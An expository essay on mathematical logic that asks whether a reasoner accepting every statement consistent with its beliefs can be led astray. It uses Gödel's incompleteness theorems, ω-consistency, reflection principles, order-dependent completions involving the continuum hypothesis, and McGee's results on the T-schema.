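# Can a reasoner who accepts new mathematics whenever it is consistent be led astray?

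## The reasoner, its rule of acceptance and Gödel's two theorems

Mathematicians accept some statements, called axioms, without proof and use logic to derive what follows from them. No list of axioms that a person or a program could recognise settles every question about the whole numbers, so a reasoner who wants more answers must eventually add new axioms and needs a rule for choosing them. The obvious rule is to accept any statement that does not contradict what the reasoner already believes. Can someone mislead a reasoner who follows this rule, perhaps only by choosing which statements it sees and in what order? How far can the reasoner check its own beliefs as it goes? Two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 bear on both questions.

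A reasoner might start with the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Someone, whom we call the presenter, shows it the statement that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, which is the negation of Goldbach's conjecture. The reasoner spends an afternoon trying to derive a contradiction from this statement and its axioms. It fails, so it accepts the statement under the rule. Each day after that, the presenter brings another statement, chosen in light of what the reasoner has already accepted. A presenter need not be hostile, or even a person. A program that prints sentences in alphabetical order also determines which statements the reasoner sees and when.

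### Theories and what they leave open

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires an algorithm that can tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies a rule of inference. A proof is then a finite sequence of statements, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements. A program can therefore check any alleged proof. It can also eventually print every theorem of the theory by going through all finite sequences of statements and discarding those that fail the check.

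The two most important theories here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that "all" and "some" range over numbers, not over sets of numbers. PA consists of Robinson arithmetic, which is a few axioms for counting, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for almost all of mathematics.

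A theory is consistent if no one can derive a contradiction from it, meaning a statement and its negation. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything and is useless as a guide. A theory is sound if all its arithmetical theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, gives the example of someone who believes in a monster on the moon and whose beliefs about monsters are consistent with each other. *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press) explains that infinitely many consistent theories in the language of arithmetic are false of the natural numbers, but that each truly describes some structure resembling them.

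It is easy to argue that PA is sound. Only the induction axioms might raise doubts, and the Open Logic Project's *Incompleteness* justifies them as follows: if 0 has a property and the property passes from each number to the next, then 1 has it, so 2 has it, and so on for every natural number. There is no comparably elementary argument for ZFC. From here on, we assume that both theories are sound for arithmetic.

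A statement is independent of a theory when the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, or CH. Georg Cantor discovered in 1874 that no one-to-one matching exists between the natural numbers and the real numbers (the points of a continuous line), so infinite sets come in more than one size. CH is the statement that no set of real numbers has a size strictly between those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* gives the two results that explain why nobody managed to settle it. Gödel showed in 1938 that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when CH is added, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that the same is true when the negation of CH is added. CH is therefore independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent, because a theory that proves a statement becomes inconsistent when the statement's negation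 is added. Gödel and Cohen themselves disagreed about whether CH nevertheless has a right answer.

A completion of a theory is a consistent theory that extends it and decides every sentence of its language. Every consistent theory has one. Salehi (2014) describes the classic construction in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Phenomenon*. It lists all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then takes them in order, adding each sentence if it is consistent with the theory built so far and adding its negation otherwise. Each step preserves consistency, because a theory that is inconsistent with φ already proves ¬φ ("not φ"), so adding ¬φ gives it no new consequences. The final theory is also consistent, because deriving a contradiction would take only finitely many of the added sentences, so the contradiction would already have been derivable at some finite stage. This construction is the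 reasoner's rule applied to a presenter who goes through the entire language.

### Programs that halt and programs that never do

Statements about numbers differ in what it would take to establish them. An existential (Σ1) sentence states that some number passes a mechanical check, meaning a calculation that is bound to finish. For example, "This program halts" states that the program has stopped after some number of steps t, and we can check any given t by running the program for t steps. A universal (Π1) sentence, such as "This program never halts", states that every number passes such a check.

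Many famous problems fit the pattern, including Goldbach's conjecture. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is equivalent to the universal sentence that this program never halts. The presenter's statement in the opening example is equivalent to the existential sentence that it halts.

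PA proves every true existential sentence. Suppose a program halts after 5,000 steps. The record of its run is finite, and each step is a small calculation. PA can reproduce each calculation, just as it proves 2 + 3 = 5 by repeatedly applying the axioms for addition. Together, these calculations prove that the number 5,000 passes the check, and one more line proves that some number passes the check. *Robinson Arithmetic is Σ1-complete* (2013), which follows a textbook by Peter Smith, gives the stronger result that Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, also proves every such sentence.

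It follows that PA refutes every false universal sentence, because such a sentence has a counterexample, and the statement that the counterexample exists is a true existential sentence. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, for example, PA refutes it, so showing that PA leaves the conjecture open would show that it is true. There is no similar guarantee that PA proves every true universal sentence. The program runs forever and no finite part of the run settles the matter, so a proof has to come from a general argument, which the axioms may not be strong enough to supply.

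### The two incompleteness theorems

Let F be a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. By the first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, F's language has a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes. The theorem also holds if F has a different vocabulary, as set theory does, but Robinson arithmetic can be translated into it.

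Gödel's own argument needed a little more than consistency. He assigned code numbers to sentences and proofs, so that "F proves the sentence A" becomes a statement about numbers. Write it Prov(A). It is an existential sentence, since it amounts to saying that some number codes a proof of A, and checking a proof is mechanical. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

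The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on the common reading of G as "I am not provable", because the argument uses only the fact that G and the statement that G is not provable have the same truth value.

If F proved G, then Prov(G) would be a true existential sentence, so F would prove it, and by the equivalence F would also prove ¬G. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. If F proved ¬G, then by the equivalence it would prove Prov(G), which says that some number codes a proof of G, although no number does. So F does not refute G either, provided it proves no false existential sentence. Rosser removed this extra condition by using a different sentence, roughly equivalent to the claim that for every proof of it in F there is a shorter disproof. If F proved Rosser's sentence, it would also prove that there is a disproof shorter than the given proof. There are only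 finitely many shorter candidates to check, and F would be inconsistent whether or not one of them was a disproof. A similar argument shows that a consistent F does not refute the sentence.

If F is consistent, then G is true. G is equivalent to a universal sentence, and if it were false, the counterexample would be a proof of G in F. F could verify that counterexample and so refute G as well as prove it, which would make F inconsistent. Anyone who believes that F is consistent therefore has a reason to believe G, whereas the consistency of ZFC gives no reason to believe or disbelieve CH. Adding G as an axiom does not make the theory complete, since the enlarged theory meets the same three conditions and has an undecided sentence of its own. PA does have completions, by the construction above, but no program can list the theorems of any of them.

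The second theorem concerns one particular sentence. Let Con(F) be ¬Prov(0 = 1), the arithmetical sentence stating that F has no proof of a contradiction. If F is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can recognise, and contains somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's (PA has plenty), then F does not prove Con(F). The theorem also needs a condition on Prov itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the now standard version, due to Martin Löb, in three parts, where F ⊢ A means that F proves A:

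1. If F ⊢ A, then F ⊢ Prov(A).
2. F ⊢ Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
3. F ⊢ Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

With these in hand, the second theorem comes out of the first by running half of Gödel's argument inside F. Assume Prov(G). By condition 3, Prov(Prov(G)). But F proves Prov(G) → ¬G, which is part of the equivalence defining G, so conditions 1 and 2 yield Prov(¬G). Now both G and ¬G are provable, hence so is 0 = 1. F can carry out every step of this, so F ⊢ Con(F) → ¬Prov(G), and since ¬Prov(G) is equivalent to G,

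F ⊢ Con(F) → G.

If F proved Con(F), it would prove G. The first theorem rules that out for a consistent F.

The second theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) from PA's own axioms, but it does not cast doubt on the consistency of arithmetic. ZFC proves Con(PA) easily, because it proves that there is an infinite set which can serve as the natural numbers. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the claim that PA is inconsistent, is itself consistent. The theorem also depends on the conditions on Prov, because logicians have devised unusual ways of expressing consistency under which a system does prove that it is consistent.

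### The consistency rule and the test it needs

Under the consistency rule, the reasoner accepts a new statement exactly when it does not contradict what the reasoner has already accepted. In the ideal version of the rule, the reasoner accepts φ if and only if no contradiction follows from φ together with its present beliefs, however long the derivation. In the practical version, the reasoner searches for a contradiction for as long as its resources allow and accepts φ if it has found none by then.

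No program can run the ideal version, for a reason that goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for any given program whether it halts. If a program could, a programmer could adapt it into a program P that takes the code of any program Q, halts if Q would run for ever on its own code, and runs for ever if Q would halt on its own code. Given its own code, P would then halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

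A program that could test whether a sentence is consistent with PA would solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program halts, we could run the tester on the sentence "this program never halts". If the program halts, PA proves that it halts, so the sentence contradicts PA. If the program never halts, the sentence is true, and adding a true sentence to the true axioms of PA cannot produce a contradiction. The sentence is therefore consistent with PA exactly when the program never halts. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no such tester can exist.

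That argument relies on the reasoner holding only true axioms, and a reasoner who has been accepting new ones for a while may no longer be in that position. The impossibility survives. Salehi derives it from the fact that a theory proves φ exactly when adding ¬φ to it produces an inconsistency, so that a general test for consistency would also be a general test for provability. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches why no consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic has a test for provability, whether its axioms are true or not. Such a theory can reproduce the verdicts of any program that always finishes. If a program could sort sentences into provable and unprovable, there would be a sentence D that the theory proves equivalent to "the program classes D as unprovable". Were D provable, the theory would prove that the program classes D as provable, and so would prove ¬D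 too. Were D unprovable, the theory would prove that the program classes it as unprovable, and so would prove D. Neither is possible, so at no stage of its career does a consistent reasoner whose beliefs include elementary arithmetic have a program for the ideal test. (A reasoner content with less could have one. The theory of addition without multiplication, Presburger arithmetic, is complete, and a program can decide what it proves.)

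If φ contradicts the reasoner's beliefs, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find the contradiction, but if φ is consistent with them, the search never ends. The reasoner cannot compute in advance how long to search, because such a bound would give it a procedure for deciding consistency, and none exists. The afternoon spent on the denial of Goldbach's conjecture gave some evidence that the denial was consistent, but a longer search might have found a contradiction.

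Undecidability and the second incompleteness theorem limit the reasoner in different ways. Undecidability means that no single method can correctly determine, for every candidate statement, whether it is consistent with the reasoner's beliefs. The reasoner may still prove in a particular case that a new axiom introduces no contradiction if the old axioms are consistent, as Gödel did for CH and Cohen did for its negation. By the second theorem, a consistent reasoner whose beliefs form a theory of the required kind cannot prove from those beliefs that they are consistent, so it cannot prove outright that they will remain consistent after it adds another.

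### What it means to be led astray

A reasoner can be led astray in four ways. First, it may accept statements that together imply a contradiction, very possibly without noticing. Gottlob Frege did this when he tried to derive arithmetic from assumptions he took to be purely logical, and Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in 1902. Second, it may accept a false statement. A sentence of arithmetic counts as true if it holds in the ordinary natural numbers, and a reasoner can accept false ones while remaining consistent.

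The reasoner may also hold a belief only because of the order in which the presenter showed it statements. The same statements in another order would have led it to believe the opposite, and nothing else it knows favours either belief. This is a failure even where truth is in dispute, as with CH, because one can recognise it without knowing which answer is right or whether there is a right answer. Finally, the reasoner may never stop changing its mind about some sentence. A reasoner who only adds axioms cannot do this with a sentence it has accepted, but one who withdraws axioms can. So can one who assigns probabilities to sentences instead of simply believing or disbelieving them, if its probability for some sentence keeps swinging up and down however many proofs it sees.

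## A consistent reasoner can accept a false statement

Suppose the reasoner starts with PA, and the presenter first shows it ¬Con(PA), which states that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. This statement is false, because PA is sound and so has no such proof. The reasoner still accepts it, because it is consistent with PA. If PA and ¬Con(PA) together led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, cite PA + ¬Con(PA) as a well-known example of a theory that is consistent but not sound. We call this theory M, for "misled".

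### A program that searches for a contradiction

A program can search through all possible proofs in PA and halt if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. Because PA is consistent, the program never halts. But ¬Con(PA) is equivalent to the statement that it does halt, so a reasoner who accepts ¬Con(PA) wrongly believes that the program halts.

The reasoner can also run the program and watch. After 1,000 steps the program is still going. PA can reproduce the calculation, so the reasoner also believes that the program has not halted by step 1,000. The same is true of every other number, which gives the reasoner an endless list of beliefs:

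- The program halts at some step.
- It has not halted by step 1.
- It has not halted by step 2.
- It has not halted by step 3, and so on.

Any finite part of this list leaves open that the program halts later. To contradict the belief that the program halts, the reasoner would need a proof that it never halts. PA has such proofs for many programs. For example, if a program keeps adding 1 to a counter and halts only if the counter returns to 0, PA proves that it never halts, and the reasoner would reject the claim that it does. For the program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1, the statement that it never halts is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

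Further calculation cannot expose the error either. PA already proves the result of any calculation that the reasoner could finish, and M is consistent and includes PA, so no result can contradict M. A proof from stronger axioms would help if the reasoner were willing to accept them. ZFC, for instance, proves Con(PA). But the reasoner compares each new statement with what it already believes, so it rejects Con(PA) whenever the presenter offers it, and for the same reason it can never accept all the axioms of ZFC. (Had Con(PA) come first, the reasoner would have accepted it and rejected ¬Con(PA).)

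One false axiom brings other false beliefs. PA can prove that everything follows from a contradiction, so the misled reasoner believes of every sentence that PA proves it. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) derives this consequence for any theory that proves its own inconsistency. For example, the reasoner believes that PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, although it does not believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It also believes that its own beliefs are inconsistent, since they include all of PA. Its beliefs are in fact consistent, but according to the article from Oxford University Press, adding the true statement Con(M) to M would produce a contradiction. The rule therefore requires the reasoner to reject Con(M) if the presenter offers it.

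### ω-consistency

M violates a condition called ω-consistency, which Gödel introduced in his 1931 paper (ω, omega, stands for the sequence of natural numbers). Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, gives the definition. A theory T is ω-consistent if there is no property φ for which both of these hold:

1. T ⊢ φ(n) for each number n = 0, 1, 2, …
2. T ⊢ ¬∀x φ(x), that is, T proves that some number lacks φ.

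M is not ω-consistent, because it proves both items when φ(n) is "the program has not halted by step n". An ω-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves both items for any φ. Every sound theory is ω-consistent, because the two items cannot both be true of the natural numbers. They can both be true of a structure with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. M describes such a structure, in which the program halts at one of the extra elements.

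Gödel needed the condition to show that a theory does not refute its sentence G. A post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *T + ~Con(T) Refutes Its Goedel Sentence*, observes that theories like M show why simple consistency was not enough. M proves that M proves every sentence, including G, so it proves ¬G. Yet G is true, because M is consistent.

### What Gödel said at Königsberg

Gödel made the general point in public before he published either theorem. *Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel* (Formica, 2011) quotes it from the published record of a round-table discussion on 7 September 1930, at the end of a Königsberg conference on the epistemology of the exact sciences. Two days earlier, John von Neumann had explained David Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics to the same audience. In Hilbert's view, statements about finite calculations have a meaning of their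 own, and mathematicians add statements about the infinite only to round out the system. The additions are harmless as long as they never lead to a false statement about calculations. Supporters of the programme usually asked instead for a proof that the whole system was consistent.

Gödel objected that these demands are not equivalent. He said that even a system shown to be consistent might prove that some number has a computable property F, although one could see by other means that no number has it. His example of a statement of this form was the negation of Goldbach's conjecture. He announced that if classical mathematics is consistent, it leaves unproved some true statements of the same type as Goldbach's conjecture. If we add the negation of such a statement as an axiom, in his words, "one obtains a consistent system in which a contentually false proposition is provable". By "contentually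 false" he meant false when read with its ordinary meaning.

Gödel announced only an early form of the first theorem at Königsberg, so ¬Con(PA) was not among his examples. Von Neumann, the only mathematician there who followed up on the announcement, wrote to Gödel on 20 November that he had proved that the consistency of mathematics is unprovable. Gödel had already submitted a paper containing both theorems. Von Neumann's proof is lost, but Formica conjectures that von Neumann noticed that the statement that a system is consistent is of Goldbach's type, so Gödel's remark applies to it.

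### Universal sentences are safe

Consistency with a theory T that includes PA does guarantee truth for universal sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture. If such a sentence is false, it has a counterexample that PA can verify, so T refutes the sentence.

The argument does not assume that T is true. Even the reasoner who has accepted ¬Con(PA) will never accept a false universal sentence under the ideal rule, but will reject some true ones, including Con(PA).

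Suppose a reasoner starts with PA and applies the ideal rule only to universal sentences, ignoring everything else. By the argument above, it never accepts a false sentence. It never rejects a true universal sentence either, because all its beliefs are true and true sentences cannot contradict one another. So it accepts exactly the true universal sentences that it sees. The presenter can withhold some of them, but the order in which it shows them doesn't affect what the reasoner ends up believing. If the presenter goes through every universal sentence, the reasoner will know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true and, for every program, whether it halts.

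No program can be this reasoner, since it would solve the halting problem. A program cannot even list all the true universal sentences. If it could, we could find out whether any other program halts by running that program alongside the list and waiting until either it halted or the sentence "this program never halts" appeared on the list, since one of these must happen. Kolmakov and Beklemishev (2018) note in *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* that if all true universal sentences are added to a theory, a program cannot in general list the consequences.

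A real reasoner has to use the practical rule, so it may accept that a program never halts when the program would have halted soon after the search ended. A longer search would have revealed this mistake, because a false universal sentence contradicts PA. Accepting ¬Con(PA) is a different kind of mistake, because no search will find a contradiction in M.

### Asking for more than consistency

Since ¬Con(PA) is a false existential sentence, we might try a stricter rule under which the reasoner accepts φ only if its beliefs and φ together prove no false existential sentence. Equivalently, every program that the enlarged theory proves to halt must halt. Logicians call this condition Σ1-soundness. It excludes ¬Con(PA), because M proves that the search program halts when in fact that program runs forever. No program can run this test either, but suppose that the reasoner can.

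The stricter test is also a consistency test. Salehi remarks that a theory is Σ1-sound exactly when it is consistent with the set of all true universal sentences. If the theory proves a false existential sentence, it contradicts that sentence's negation, which is a true universal sentence. Conversely, suppose the theory contradicts some true universal sentences. A derivation uses only finitely many of them, and we can combine these into one true universal sentence U by running all their checks together. The theory then proves ¬U, which is a false existential sentence.

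Let R be the sentence "PA proves no false existential sentence". R is a reflection principle, which *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes as an axiom stating that whatever a theory proves of a certain form is true. R is true because PA is sound. The presenter now offers ¬R, the claim that PA proves that some program halts although it never does. ¬R is false but passes the stricter test.

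To see why, suppose that it fails. Then PA + ¬R contradicts some true universal sentence U, so PA + U proves R. The theory PA + U can now carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA + U is inconsistent. Then PA proves ¬U.
2. ¬U is an existential sentence, so by R it is true.
3. But U is an axiom, so this is a contradiction, and PA + U is consistent after all.

PA + U would then prove its own consistency. But PA + U is consistent, because all its axioms are true, and an algorithm can recognise those axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it therefore cannot prove its own consistency, so ¬R passes the test.

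This is the simplest case of a more general argument. Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) give that argument for sentences of any complexity in *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, and credit it to a referee of an earlier paper. Kolmakov and Beklemishev reach the same conclusion differently. They point out that provability from a theory together with all true universal sentences satisfies Löb's three conditions, so the usual proof of the second theorem still works.

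¬R is one level more complicated than an existential sentence. It states that there is a program, together with a PA-proof that the program halts, such that for every number t the program is still running at step t. A reasoner who accepts ¬R cannot name the program, because any particular program that PA proves halts does halt, and PA can verify this by reproducing the run. The reasoner thus believes, for each particular proof, that the program halts, while also believing that some program with such a proof never halts. PA + ¬R is therefore not ω-consistent, although it is Σ1-sound.

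### Asking for ω-consistency

We could make ω-consistency the test, which would exclude both ¬Con(PA) and ¬R. When Gödel introduced the condition, he described it as much weaker than assuming that every provable sentence is true, but Salehi observes that Gödel never showed why. The logician Georg Kreisel showed why in 1955, with an argument that also shows that this test fails.

By Gödel's method there is a sentence K for which PA proves

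K ↔ "PA + K is not ω-consistent".

K has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that passes a check". Salehi proves that adding a true sentence σ of this form to an ω-consistent theory T leaves it ω-consistent. Daniel Isaacson showed that at least one of T + σ and T + ¬σ must be ω-consistent. Since σ is true, some x makes it true. For that x and each particular y, "there is a z that passes the check" is a true existential sentence, so T proves it. But ¬σ implies that it fails for some y, so T + ¬σ is ω-inconsistent. Therefore T + σ is ω-consistent.

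Suppose K were true. Then PA + K would be ω-consistent, because K is a true sentence of the required form. But K states that PA + K is not ω-consistent, which is a contradiction. So K is false, which means that PA + K is ω-consistent and the reasoner accepts K. Salehi also shows that PA proves K equivalent to the simpler statement that PA is not ω-consistent. The same trick has now worked against three tests. Each time, the presenter offers the false claim that PA itself fails the test, and that claim passes.

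If a reasoner's successive theories are all consistent, then so is their limit, the theory containing everything it ever accepts, as in the construction of a completion. But Salehi shows that ω-consistency can be lost in the limit. A reasoner can start with PA + K and go through all the sentences of arithmetic, adding each sentence or its negation. By Isaacson's result, it can always choose one that keeps its theory ω-consistent. The limit then decides every sentence of arithmetic, and the only ω-consistent theory that does so is the set of all true sentences. Since the limit contains K, which is false, it is not ω-consistent, even though every step passed the ω-consistency test.

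The reasoner might instead extend the ban on false existential sentences to more complicated ones, such as those of the same form as ¬R. Suzuki and Yokoyama's argument applies at every level of complexity. For each level, the claim that PA proves a false sentence of that level is false, yet adding it to PA gives a theory that proves no false sentence of that level.

Demanding full soundness would exclude every false sentence, but no formula of arithmetic expresses that demand. Alfred Tarski showed that no such formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's method would produce a sentence equivalent to its own falsity, which could be neither true nor false. Any test that a formula of arithmetic expresses must therefore either pass some false sentence or exclude some true one. The reasoner excludes some true sentences when it ignores everything except universal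 sentences.

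## The order in which independent statements are offered

Two reasoners start from ZFC and follow the ideal rule. One sees CH before its negation, and the other sees them in the reverse order. Both statements are consistent with ZFC, so each reasoner accepts the one it sees first and then has to reject the other. They apply the same test to the same statements without error, yet they disagree about CH, and neither has any reason for its view except that it saw that statement first.

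### Lindenbaum's construction

The order also matters when the presenter offers every sentence of the language. A reasoner who starts from a consistent theory such as PA and accepts each sentence that is consistent with those already accepted always ends up with a completion of that theory. This construction proves Lindenbaum's lemma, that every consistent theory has a completion. It works for any order of the sentences, but different orders can give different completions.

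Statements are mutually independent if every way of affirming some of them and denying the rest is consistent with the starting theory. A set of n such statements can be settled in 2ⁿ ways, and the presenter can bring about any of them by choosing, for each statement, whether to offer it or its negation first. Twenty statements allow more than a million outcomes. By the first incompleteness theorem, every theory that the reasoner reaches from PA in finitely many steps leaves some sentence undecided, so the presenter always has another choice to make. PA therefore has as many completions as there are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which is more than there are natural numbers.

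The presenter can lead the reasoner to any of these completions. It chooses one and, for each sentence and its negation, first shows whichever belongs to that completion. The reasoner accepts this sentence because it is consistent with their existing beliefs, which all come from the same completion. They then reject the other because it contradicts a sentence they have already accepted.

One completion of PA is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so some order would give the reasoner every truth and no falsehood. No program can produce that order. Suppose that a program prints all the sentences of arithmetic in some order. A formula of arithmetic can then describe which ones the reasoner accepts: it accepts the nth sentence if there is a sequence of n verdicts, ending in "accept", in which each verdict correctly reflects whether the new sentence contradicts those accepted earlier.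 By Tarski's theorem, no formula picks out exactly the true sentences. The reasoner's final beliefs are therefore not exactly the true sentences, and since they include every sentence or its negation, at least one of them is false. So a program that prints sentences in alphabetical order, with no aim at all, also leads the ideal reasoner to a false belief. (This does not conflict with the safe rule for universal sentences, because here the reasoner judges every sentence it sees.)

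### Three statements of which any two are compatible

When the presenter offers a statement and its negation, the reasoner can at least see that it faces a choice. A choice can also be much harder to notice. Suppose that the reasoner starts from ZFC and the presenter has three statements to show it:

- CH, the continuum hypothesis.
- Con(ZFC), which states that ZFC is consistent.
- D, which states that if CH is true, then ZFC is inconsistent.

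In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. D is therefore true if CH is false or if ZFC is inconsistent.

The three statements are jointly inconsistent, because CH and D together imply that ZFC is inconsistent. But any two of them are consistent together with ZFC. The proof uses a slightly stronger form of the results of Gödel and Cohen. If σ is any statement about the natural numbers and ZFC + σ is consistent, then ZFC + σ + CH and ZFC + σ + ¬CH are both consistent.

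For CH, Gödel used what he called constructible sets. We build them in stages, starting from nothing and continuing beyond the finite stages, and at each stage we add only those collections of earlier sets that a formula can define. Gödel proved in ZFC that the constructible sets satisfy every axiom of ZFC, and also CH. If someone derived a contradiction from ZFC, σ and CH, we could therefore reread every line of the derivation as a statement about constructible sets only, and obtain a contradiction from ZFC and σ alone. The rereading does not affect σ, because the natural numbers are all constructible.

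For ¬CH, Cohen invented a method called forcing. It starts from a structure that satisfies ZFC and adds new real numbers, using a system of finite pieces of information about them. Cohen showed how to choose the system so that the larger structure still satisfies ZFC but has too many real numbers for CH to hold. Forcing adds no natural numbers, so σ keeps its truth value here as well.

We can now check the three pairs:

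- **CH and Con(ZFC).** ZFC does not prove ¬Con(ZFC), which is false, because we are assuming that ZFC is sound for arithmetic. So ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, and by Gödel's argument we can add CH.
- **CH and D.** By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), so ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent. By Gödel's argument we can add CH, and D follows from ¬Con(ZFC).
- **Con(ZFC) and D.** ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, so by forcing we can add ¬CH, and D follows from ¬CH.

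The reasoner therefore accepts the first two statements that it sees and rejects the third. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Rejects | Ends up believing |
|---|---|---|
| CH, D, Con(ZFC) | Con(ZFC) | CH is true and ZFC is inconsistent |
| D, CH, Con(ZFC) | Con(ZFC) | CH is true and ZFC is inconsistent |
| CH, Con(ZFC), D | D | CH is true and ZFC is consistent |
| Con(ZFC), CH, D | D | CH is true and ZFC is consistent |
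| Con(ZFC), D, CH | CH | CH is false and ZFC is consistent |
| D, Con(ZFC), CH | CH | CH is false and ZFC is consistent |

In the two orders where Con(ZFC) comes last, the reasoner ends up believing that its starting axioms are inconsistent. This belief is a false statement of arithmetic, although every step passed the test and the presenter never offered ¬Con(ZFC) itself. CH and D lead to a false statement about numbers only when the reasoner accepts both. By the results above, ZFC + CH proves no statement about the natural numbers that ZFC does not already prove. The same holds for ZFC + ¬CH, and so for ZFC + D, since D follows from ¬CH.

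The stricter test from the previous section, which requires that the reasoner's beliefs prove no false existential sentence, would prevent this. The reasoner would accept Con(ZFC) whenever it came, but its view of CH would still depend on the order, because it would accept whichever of CH and D came first and reject the other.

### Contradictions that take too long to find

The contradiction among CH, D and Con(ZFC) takes only a few lines to derive, so even a reasoner limited to the practical rule would find it. But the presenter can choose statements whose contradiction takes too long to find. We saw that no program can compute how long the reasoner must search, so for any computable limit on the search, some statement contradicts the reasoner's beliefs but has no refutation within that limit.

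The presenter can write one down directly. Let N be 10¹⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By Gödel's method there is a sentence S for which ZFC proves

S ↔ "ZFC has no proof of S with fewer than N symbols".

If ZFC had a proof of S with fewer than N symbols, it would also prove ¬S, because the finite check that verifies such a proof can be formalized in ZFC. ZFC is consistent, so no such proof exists, and S is true. ZFC does prove S, with a longer proof that checks every string of fewer than N symbols and shows that none of them is a proof of S.

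The presenter now offers ¬S. It contradicts ZFC, but deriving a contradiction from ¬S amounts to proving S, which takes about N symbols. The reasoner gives up long before that and accepts ¬S. A person who trusts ZFC can use the argument in the last paragraph to see in a minute that S is true. That argument assumes ZFC is consistent, which the reasoner cannot prove from ZFC.

A longer search does not solve the problem. Suppose the reasoner searches up to f(k) symbols before it accepts a statement of k symbols, where f is any increasing function that a program can compute. The presenter can choose N somewhat larger than f(1,000,000). If the program for f is short, the presenter can describe N in few symbols, so the sentence has far fewer than a million symbols and the reasoner stops searching too early. If the program is long, the presenter uses a larger number in place of a million.

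The presenter can also split the contradiction between two statements that are each consistent with ZFC:

1. CH or ¬S.
2. Not CH, or ¬S.

Since ZFC proves S, it also proves that the first statement, S → CH, is equivalent to CH and that the second, S → ¬CH, is equivalent to ¬CH. Together they imply ¬S, so they contradict ZFC. A refutation of the pair cannot be much shorter than a refutation of ¬S, because ¬S implies each of them in one line. The ideal reasoner would accept whichever statement came first and reject the other. The practical reasoner accepts both, which makes its beliefs inconsistent. It can continue indefinitely without noticing unless it keeps searching for a contradiction, and to correct the error it must be willing to withdraw an axiom when it finds one.

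### Accepting as much about truth as consistency allows

Philosophers have proposed versions of the consistency rule for particular kinds of statement. One proposal concerns instances of the T-schema, "'p' is true if and only if p", such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Paul Horwich holds that a theory of truth needs only these instances as axioms. But the instance for the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", states that the liar sentence is true if and only if it is not true. In his 1990 book *Truth*, Horwich therefore proposed that the theory should avoid contradictions like the liar's, exclude as few instances as possible, and describe the excluded ones as simply as possible.

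Suppose a presenter shows the reasoner one instance of the schema after another, and the reasoner accepts each that is consistent with the earlier ones and with arithmetic. It ends up with a maximal consistent set of instances, meaning that no further instance fits. McGee (1992), in *Maximal consistent sets of instances of Tarski's schema (T)*, replied to Horwich that many such sets exist and that they contradict one another. Incurvati and Murzi (2014), in *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naïve Comprehension*, give the proof. Take any sentence φ whatever. By Gödel's method there is a sentence B equivalent to

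"φ if and only if B is true".

If φ is true, then B is equivalent to "B is true", as the T-schema requires. If φ is false, then B is equivalent to "B is not true", so B behaves like the liar sentence and its instance of the T-schema fails. The instance for B therefore holds exactly when φ does, and Robinson arithmetic proves this equivalence.

So for every sentence φ there is an instance of the T-schema that is equivalent to φ. When the presenter offers that instance, it is offering φ, even if φ has nothing to do with truth. For example, let φ be ¬Con(PA). The instance for the corresponding B is consistent with PA, so the reasoner accepts it as a fact about truth and now believes that arithmetic is inconsistent. Since every sentence has an equivalent instance, a maximal consistent set of instances also decides every sentence of the language, and no program can list its consequences. Zhang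 and Horsten (2023) add that McGee found uncountably many such sets, each incompatible with the others. McGee concluded that the requirement is "both too weak and too strong", as quoted in a review of *Maximal consistent sets of instances of Tarski's schema (T)* (1993). It is too strong because nobody can construct a theory that meets it, and too weak because such a theory might have none of the useful features of our ordinary notion of truth.

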